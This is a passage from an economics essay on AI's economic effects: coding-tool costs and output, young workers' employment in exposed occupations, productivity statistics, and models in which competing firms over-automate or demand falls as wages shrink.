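The company's spending on its main AI tool rose from 42 dollars per programmer per month in July 2025 to 856 dollars in April 2026. If AI accounts for 14 of each programmer's 44 monthly pull requests, as the main estimate implies, each extra pull request cost about 61 dollars. A programmer who costs 12,000 dollars a month and submits 21 pull requests without AI costs about 570 dollars per pull request. By the cost rule, the tool would be worth buying even if the extra pull requests were worth only a ninth as much as those submitted without it.

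This calculation leaves out the time that colleagues spend checking the code. The company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent. Programmers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. But that measure would miss defects that build up slowly, and He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

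Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gain further in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person a year earlier. The table sums their estimates for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

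| Stage | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release, which is a version of the software that the programmer publishes for people to use, is the closest of these measures to a finished product. The figure for releases may be slightly too low because it leaves out agents that work alone, which can't publish a release themselves. The gain in pull requests is much larger than the 46 percent at He and colleagues' company. People may adopt a tool just when they are starting a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of about 23 percent after people adopted it, compared with 109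 percent for agents that work alongside a programmer.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to weak links. At each stage, people have to turn the previous stage's output into something larger, such as turning separate changes into a working program. From the effects of autocomplete, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the previous stage's output and human effort, with a weight of 75 percent on that output. The elasticity is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy.

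The earlier formula for unlimited software shows what these numbers imply. If the amount of code became infinite while people worked as before, output at the next stage could rise to at most

0.25^(−1/3) = 1.59 times its old level

After four more stages, releases can rise by at most 9 percent, however much code programmers write. Autocomplete roughly tripled the lines of code they wrote, and the same calculation predicts that this would raise releases by almost the full 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that Demirer and colleagues measured.

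Agents do better than this because they also take over some of the later stages. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised releases by a further 20 percent. Almost all of this increase came from one tool, Claude Code, whose users published 29 percent more releases. People who adopted OpenAI's Codex for the same kind of work changed almost nine times as much code but published no more releases than before.

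The results support both sides in the dispute about bottlenecks. People limited how much of the gain reached the finished product, as Jones and Tonetti would expect. But developers began to automate the next stages within a few years, as Coey would expect of firms that invest where the bottleneck is. The estimate of 0.25 is tentative, since it comes from fitting a very simple model to a handful of averages.

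New apps are valuable only if people use them. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became popular to about 100,000 in April 2026, and Google's store and the Chrome browser's store grew too. Demirer and colleagues added up how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, and found that the total did not rise in any of these stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 percent to 86 percent during 2025.

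Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not even help people find ones that suited them better. That conclusion seems too strong. If launches doubled from 45,000 a month to 90,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 percent to 14, the number of apps that found a small audience would still rise from about 9,500 to 12,600. Some users might have switched to an app they liked more without using apps more overall. The data also end about a year after agents became widely available, and they leave out software that companies sell to other businesses or write for themselves, such as an insurer's new claims system.

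Whether AI tools are worth their price therefore depends on whether customers want the extra software that firms release. Spending $856 a month on the tools adds about 7 percent to the cost of a programmer who costs $12,000 a month. That is a good purchase if useful releases rise by 30 percent, but the money is wasted if the firm releases 30 percent more and customers want none of the additional software.

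### Whether firms are hiring fewer people

US payroll records show no sign that AI has caused widespread job losses. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment had grown by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent overall.

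Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no such gap. The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and pay barely changed.

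Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use the AI model Claude to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do the tasks themselves. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff, who do more of the routine work that software can learn from written instructions.

Even so, the effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the exposed occupations in 2022. If AI caused the whole gap, it removed at most slightly more than 1 percent of all jobs. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also find that exposure is associated with falling employment only among young workers, and they infer only a slight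 effect on total unemployment.

AI may not have caused the gap, because the occupations most exposed to it are mostly ones people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work makes it harder to supervise and train beginners, so firms prefer experienced staff. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the analysis, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared.

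When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to their payroll data, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths fell only from 18 percentage points to 15. One possible reason their result differed from Lambert and Schindler's is that they counted young people in jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hiring. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who had been to college reduced the gap more, to 9 points. Adjusting for remote work and interest rates as well reduced it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI is the cause.

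Some of the strongest evidence for each explanation comes from timing. The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. But Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used American administrative records that match employers with their employees and found that hiring dropped abruptly right after ChatGPT's release. Over the next ten quarters, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

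An immediate drop is slightly doubtful evidence of automation, since few firms could have handed junior jobs to a chatbot within weeks. Some employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If so, part of the drop reflects managers' beliefs about AI, which may have been wrong.

Exposure also measures what AI could do in an occupation rather than what firms use it for. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided this problem by linking surveys of actual AI use in Denmark to official employment records. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, they found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their study predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 and covers one small country.

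EPI's *Class of 2026* attributes recent graduates' difficulties in the job market to weak hiring across the American economy and finds no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

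The two explanations could also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work turned junior jobs into separate, routine tasks that a machine could read. A manager who already sends a junior employee written instructions and gets back a finished document has less to reorganise when software can do that work.

### Why national statistics show little yet

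American labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, grew by between 2 and 3 percent in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the average of about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, but no faster than during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004. Total output grew by 2.8 percent in 2024 and a little over 2 percent in 2025, but it is a poorer measure than productivity of what firms have gained from using AI, because building data centres adds to output before anyone uses the computers inside.

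In late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers how much time generative AI saved them. The savings averaged 1.4 percent of working hours across all workers, including those who didn't use it. The economists calculated that this could amount to a productivity gain of about 1.1 percent in total, or roughly half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release.

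That would be a respectable start, but the estimate assumes that workers judge the time saved correctly and use it productively. The programmers in METR's trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them slower. McKinsey's survey suggests that much of the time saved doesn't increase earnings. The true figure for 2024 could therefore be well below 1.1 percent, though newer tools have probably increased it since.

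A transformative technology could easily look like this in its early years. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year and the contribution doubles every year. After three years it has raised output by 0.7 percent, which is hard to detect because statisticians often revise annual growth by several tenths of a point. In the eighth year it adds 12.8 points. A technology whose contribution stopped rising at 0.4 points would have the same first three years, so we can't tell from current national figures which of the two AI resembles.

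Reorganisation can even make productivity look worse at first. Suppose an insurer's staff spend $2 million worth of time rewriting rules and testing software that will save $1 million a year. Meanwhile they settle fewer claims, so measured productivity falls even though they are building something valuable. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and the recovery that follows the productivity J-curve. They estimated that, if investments of this kind in computers and software were counted, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16 percent higher than the official measure. The long delay before electric motors raised productivity in factories had a similar cause.

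But an economy in which AI never achieves much could also begin with disappointing figures. The J-curve means weak productivity growth is compatible with a later boom, but it doesn't make the boom any more likely. Anyone who relies on it should be willing to name a date by which they expect the recovery.

### How large an effect would decide between the views

The first evidence could come from individual firms. By the end of 2028, companies that introduced agents in 2025 will have had three years to reorganise around them. A useful test would compare their cost of settling a claim or releasing a product with the cost at similar firms that made little use of AI. If AI cut costs by 20 percent at firms that make up 40 percent of the economy, it would save about 8 percent of the whole economy's costs. A 2 percent cut at the same firms would save only 0.8 percent, and most of the automation would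 be so-so.

National productivity growth is more reliably measured as a five-year average, because it can jump for a year or two when an economy recovers from a recession. If American productivity growth averaged 5 percent or more a year from 2028 to 2032, it would be faster than in any five-year period since official records began in 1947. Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year and Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation would then almost certainly be wrong, unless something other than AI explained the growth.

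An average below 3 percent would be strong evidence against their fast simulation, in which the whole economy grows by more than 6 percent a year from 2030. It would also make McCluskey's forecast of at least 30 percent by 2040 very hard to believe, because the growth rate would have to rise by a third every year for eight years to get there from 3 percent in 2032. An average between 3 and 5 percent would mean that AI had produced a boom at least as good as the one from computers, but it would be too early to know whether the boom would last.

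These results can't refute the slow version of the profit claim, because change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution doesn't need exceptional growth if it takes many decades. That version depends more on how long the gains last than on how high growth climbs. Productivity growth from computers faded after about ten years. If productivity growth were still above 3 percent in 2045, after two decades of widespread AI use, firms would have found a longer-lasting source of growth than computers alone.

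## Whether automation can continue once wages fall

The fourth condition for the profit claim is that firms can still fund automation and sell their products as wages fall. If most firms cut their wage bills at once, they could lose the customers who buy their products or the savings that pay for new machines. Automation might then stall even though each step saved somebody money. This danger arises when workers have less to spend in total, and a falling labour share alone isn't enough to cause it.

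### Why firms might automate more than is good for them

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms would keep automating even if they all foresaw that it would ruin their own market. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, but when the workers it lays off spend less, its rivals bear part of the lost sales. The rivals' part of the loss is called a demand externality.

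In one example, AI does a task for 30 percent of the worker's wage, so a firm saves 70 dollars for every 100 dollars in wages it replaces. The laid-off worker recovers 30 of those 100 dollars through a new job or benefits, which leaves her 70 dollars poorer. Workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so the sector loses 35 dollars in sales. If five equal firms share the market, the firm that laid her off loses only 7 dollars of those sales.

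Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. Suppose that integrating AI costs nothing for the easiest task and that the cost rises steadily to 100 dollars for the hardest. Each firm automates until the next task would cost more to integrate than the firm would gain. With five firms the gain is 70 minus 7, or 63 dollars, so they automate 63 percent of tasks. Firms that acted together would count the full 35 dollars of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. In general,

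share automated by competing firms = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share that maximises their joint profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the sales the sector loses per task, N is the number of firms and k is the cost of integrating the hardest task. The table gives the results for a firm with 100 tasks and a wage bill of 10,000 dollars.

| Firms in the sector | Tasks automated | Change in each firm's profit | Change in workers' income |
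|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 percent | +$613 | −25 percent |
| 2 | 53 percent | +$459 | −37 percent |
| 5 | 63 percent | +$221 | −44 percent |
| Very many | 70 percent | 0 | −49 percent |

With very many firms, each saves 4,900 dollars on wages but spends 2,450 on integration and loses 2,450 in sales. The owners therefore gain nothing from automation, and the workers lose half their income. A single firm would bear all the lost sales itself, so it would choose the rate of automation that is best for it.

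Firms can even end up worse off than if nobody had automated. Suppose AI costs 80 dollars a task, saving only 20, and integration is free. With ten firms, each expects to lose 3.50 dollars of its own sales for every task it automates and to save 20, so all of them automate everything. Each then loses 35 dollars in sales per task and is 15 dollars worse off. A firm that alone refused to automate would still lose 31.50 dollars in sales per task and would save nothing. An agreement to hold back on automation would therefore collapse unless somebody could enforce it.

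None of this makes automation stop. In the model, a firm's best rate of automation doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so the firm doesn't slow down as they lay people off. A firm refrains only if its share of the lost sales is larger than its saving. In the example with 20-dollar savings, that would be true only of a monopolist. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore describe a process that continues past the point where it benefits the firms. This harms owners and workers, but it doesn't contradict the claim that profit-seeking keeps automation going.

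### How much depends on the assumptions

The comparison between 70 percent and 35 percent includes only the profits of the sector's firms. In the model, firms make as much as before and cut the price until everything sells. A unit that sold for 100 dollars at first would sell for 75.50 dollars once very many firms had automated 70 percent of their tasks. Customers who kept their incomes would gain from the lower price. Firms that agreed to automate less would partly be protecting their prices, much as a cartel does.

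The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear. If owners spent half their profits on the sector's products, five firms would automate 58 percent of tasks instead of 63 percent, while a very large number of firms would still automate about 70 percent.

In that case, the excess persists because of how the model accounts for integration costs. Owners who spend half of each 70 dollars saved put 35 dollars back, exactly as much as the displaced worker stopped spending. The remaining shortfall comes entirely from integration costs, which the model treats as money that leaves the sector for good. In reality, firms pay those costs to engineers and software companies, who also buy things. If those recipients spent at the same rate as the owners, the excess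 would vanish in this example. It would remain for so-so automation, since owners who gain 20 dollars can't replace 35 dollars of spending.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a one-sector model understates the danger, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But owners, engineers and AI suppliers spend money in other industries too. Across the whole economy, every dollar a firm pays out or keeps is somebody's income, so total demand falls only if the recipients neither spend nor invest it.

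The basic model also holds wages fixed. If automating 30 percent of tasks pushed the wage down from 100 dollars to 60, the saving from using AI that costs 30 dollars would shrink from 70 dollars to 30. With very many firms, automation would then stop at 30 percent of tasks instead of 70. Under the cost rule, falling wages therefore limit automation much more than the loss of customers does. But this limit weakens as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of AI fell to 10 dollars while the wage stayed at 60, the saving would rise to 50 dollars and firms would start automating again. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall in their model, firms still automate more than is best for them, but the excess is smaller. They add that a labour market hardly solves the problem if it corrects itself by driving wages down to the cost of a machine.

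Contrary to common hopes, the authors find that more productive AI makes the excess larger, because each firm produces more to take customers from its rivals and these attempts cancel out. They also find that the excess would turn into a shortage if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, since firms would then ignore the extra customers they were creating for each other. They consider a shortage unlikely soon because past layoffs have usually left workers with large and lasting losses of income.

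The model covers a single period and has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls. It can therefore show that competing firms have no reason of their own to limit automation, but it can't show how far total spending in a real economy would drop.

### A monopolist that produces less

Automation could also reduce how much an economy produces. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, imagines an economy where one firm is the only seller and the only employer. The firm has a fixed stock of capital, such as computers and buildings, which it can use with an old method that needs workers or a new one that doesn't.

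At the paper's parameters, the firm at first makes about 96 units of output and pays about 44 of them in wages, leaving 52 for the owners. As the new method improves, the firm starts to move capital away from its workers. By the time a unit of capital can make 1.2 units of output by itself, the firm employs nobody. It then makes only 60 units, all of which go to the owners. Their income has risen by 8 units, while output has fallen by more than a third. In Barkan's simulation, the drop in output reaches about 40 percent, which is larger than the drop the American economy suffered in the Great Depression.

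Output recovers as the machines improve. In this example, it regains its old level when a unit of capital can make 1.92 units of output, a further improvement of 60 percent. Barkan warns that the recovery might never come, because a collapse in production could cause a financial crisis that stops the machines from improving. Redistribution would help less than usual during the slump because there would be less to share.

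Two assumptions seem to matter more than the lack of competition, which Barkan emphasises. The first is that nobody will work for less than 2 units of output. Even if many firms competed under the same equations, the new method would bid up the price of capital until no employer could afford to pay 2 units, and production would fall by a similar amount. The second is that the stock of capital is fixed. If a firm could build more machines, it would not have to take them from its workers, and the owners' extra income could pay for them. So the model describes a possible slump during a very fast transition, when firms automate faster than anyone can build machines. It also shows that a change can raise profits without raising output.

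### A stress test for the whole economy

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) stress-tests an economy that adopts AI very quickly, much as regulators test whether banks would survive a severe recession. The test includes a feedback loop in which layoffs reduce spending, firms with weaker sales automate more to restore their margins, and spending falls again. New tasks for people work against this loop.

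Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions about these forces. In the median simulation, new tasks absorb the displaced workers and there is no crisis. About 14 percent of the simulations produce a crisis, with a shortfall in demand of more than 30 percent. That share depends on the assumptions Chen chose, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

In the scenario where AI's capability grows by 20 percent a year and governments do nothing, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years. American consumption fell by 5 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Total output might not fall, because AI would be producing more while people were buying less, so the usual warning signs could be missing.

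Much of this comes from the assumption that owners spend little of any extra profit. In the simulations, people spend 85 cents of each extra dollar of wages but only 15 cents of each extra dollar of profit, so spending falls by 7 dollars when 10 dollars move from wages to profits. Chen notes that studies put the figure for profits at 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, spending would fall by only 5 dollars, and the feedback loop would be weaker. The stated condition for a runaway loop is also doubtful. The equation in the printed outline of the proof implies that replacing workers faster makes the labour share more stable, the opposite of the text's conclusion.

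The best reason to take the danger seriously is that the Americans who spend the most are also highly exposed to AI. The top fifth of earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and many of them do office work. Chen calculates that a 10 percent loss of income, weighted by each group's exposure, would reduce consumption by 3.9 percent, with 3.5 percentage points of that drop coming from the top fifth. But many of these households also own shares, so higher profits would replace part of their lost pay.

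Falling prices could also help. If AI halves the price of legal advice, a client with less money may still buy as much of it. But firms with little competition may keep the savings, and AI may do little to reduce the cost of housing or hospital care. Debts also don't shrink when prices fall. Chen estimates that a permanent 20 percent pay cut raises the yearly chance of default from about 2 percent to 18 percent for a borrower whose income is one and a half times her debt payments.

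Such defaults could interrupt automation even if firms still wanted it. Banks and private lenders that were losing money on mortgages would lend less for data centres and software, at least for a while. Chen points out that the risk of a wider crisis also depends on whether many borrowers lose income at the same time and whether they can renegotiate their loans. Private lending already had weaknesses before AI, and higher interest rates could also expose them.

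### When machines can pay for more machines

Workers also supply savings, for instance through pension funds that buy shares and bonds. If wages shrank before the economy had built the machines it needed, automation could run short of money. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call the point at which this risk ends automation breakaway. It occurs when saving from the income of machines covers the investment needed to maintain them and continue automating.

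They separate ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment, from "artificial labour", meaning AI that does a worker's tasks but that people can buy and accumulate like capital. The condition is

σK × YK + σΛ × YΛ ≥ T

where YK is the income of ordinary capital, YΛ is the income of artificial labour, each σ is the fraction of that income that its owners save, and T is the investment required.

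Suppose owners save 30 percent of both kinds of income, and automation advances as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 95 |
| Wages | 50 | 38 |
| Income of ordinary capital | 30 | 28.5 |
| Income of artificial labour | 20 | 28.5 |
| Saving from machine income | 15 | 17.1 |
| Investment required | 16 | 17 |
| Surplus | −1 | +0.1 |

Before the change, owners' savings fall 1 short of what automation requires, so workers' savings must cover the rest. Afterwards, owners' savings are enough, even though the economy is smaller. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in general. More automation changes total output and moves income from workers to owners. Even if output falls, the shift in income can be large enough to raise owners' savings.

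It is less clear why firms would choose automation that lowers output. In the model, this happens when AI takes over tasks that people did better. An insurer that follows the cost rule would normally leave such tasks to its staff. Edhan and Hellman take the pace of automation as given rather than deriving it from firms' decisions. But taxes that favour machines over workers, or market power like that of Barkan's monopolist, could make a firm automate at a loss to the economy.

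Breakaway may not last once the economy reaches it. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1 percent of all tasks each year costs five times as much when a tenth of tasks are left to automate as when half are. Owners' savings have to grow fast enough to cover this rising cost, although the required pace of automation may slow when few tasks remain.

Wages don't have to fall. In the model, adding AI always increases owners' savings, but it reduces labour income only if AI is a very close substitute for people. If a third of income goes to ordinary capital, the elasticity of substitution between people and AI would have to be above 3 for labour income to fall. Below that, the same investment brings breakaway closer and also raises workers' pay. Even where total pay falls towards zero, the few people who still have jobs could earn well.

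Rich countries may not be far from meeting this condition, because owners already do much of the saving. Chen puts the labour share of American business income at 56 percent, which leaves 44 percent for owners. If they saved 40 percent of that, they could pay for investment worth almost 18 percent of output, roughly what the United States invests privately today. Faster automation would need more investment, but it would probably also raise owners' share of income, so a lack of savings is a smaller threat to automation than a lack of customers.

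The two threats are connected, because money that owners save pays for machines but doesn't buy what the machines make. Edhan and Hellman assume that savings always turn into investment, so in their model automation speeds up when owners save more. In Chen's model and in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, demand falls because owners save. Which view is right depends on whether owners can find anything worth building.

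### What could replace workers' spending

Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays out 60 in wages and 40 in profits. Workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners spend 40 percent, so consumption is 70 and investment makes up the other 30. Automation then moves 30 units from wages to profits while output stays the same. Workers now spend 27 and owners spend 28, so consumption falls to 55, and other spending must rise by 15 for firms to sell everything they produce.

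Owners could make up for workers' lost spending, but they would have to spend 61 percent of their income instead of 40, a large change for people who can already afford most of what they want. They would also buy different things than workers did. A maker of cheap cars could go bankrupt while a maker of yachts had a long waiting list, so many firms would lose their markets even if total demand held up.

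Investment could fill the gap if it rose from 30 units to 45. That is high, but China has invested more than 40 percent of its output for many years. A rapid expansion of data centres, power stations and robot factories could absorb much output while wages fell, and it would need few consumers at first. But investors build a data centre because they expect someone to pay for its services. If the eventual customers are other expanding companies, the boom can last as long as investors believe in it, but a loss of confidence would remove the demand all at once.

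Central banks can encourage both kinds of spending by cutting interest rates, but only up to a point. The US Federal Reserve held its main rate near zero from the end of 2008 until the end of 2015, and unemployment still took years to come down.

Transfers are the most direct way to replace the lost spending. In the example, a government that taxed owners 30 units and gave the money to workers would restore spending to 70. The owners would keep 40 units, the same as before automation, and so gain nothing from it. If automation also raised output, the government could maintain spending and still leave the owners better off. The timing of transfers matters as well as their size. In Chen's simulation with rapid progress, transfers at a rate of 10 percent that begin within six months keep the labour share above 40 percent, whereas without any response it falls towards zero. But if automation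 could continue only with transfers, the profit motive alone would not be enough.

A universal basic income keeps people spending but doesn't reduce automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the payment raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it replaces its workers. It might increase automation by attracting new firms to the sector. In their example, going from five firms to ten would raise the automation rate from 63 percent to 66.5 percent. A tax on profits doesn't change the rate either, because the most profitable level of automation is the same before and after the tax.

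Help that goes only to displaced workers does more to reduce excess automation. If benefits and retraining replaced 65 percent of lost pay instead of 30, each automated task would reduce the sector's sales by 17.50 dollars instead of 35. A sector with very many firms would still automate 70 percent of its tasks, but the rate that maximised the firms' joint profit would rise to 52.5 percent. Giving workers shares in their companies also reduces the excess in the model, though it doesn't eliminate it unless workers spend all their income in the sector.

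As a remedy, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates the task. With very many firms, the tax would be 35 dollars. The saving from automating a task would then fall from 70 dollars to 35, and firms would stop automating at 35 percent of tasks. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax would shrink as displaced workers found better jobs. The government would have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad if only one country charged the tax. If owners, engineers and AI suppliers put enough of their income back into the economy, the tax should be lower than 35 dollars and might be zero.
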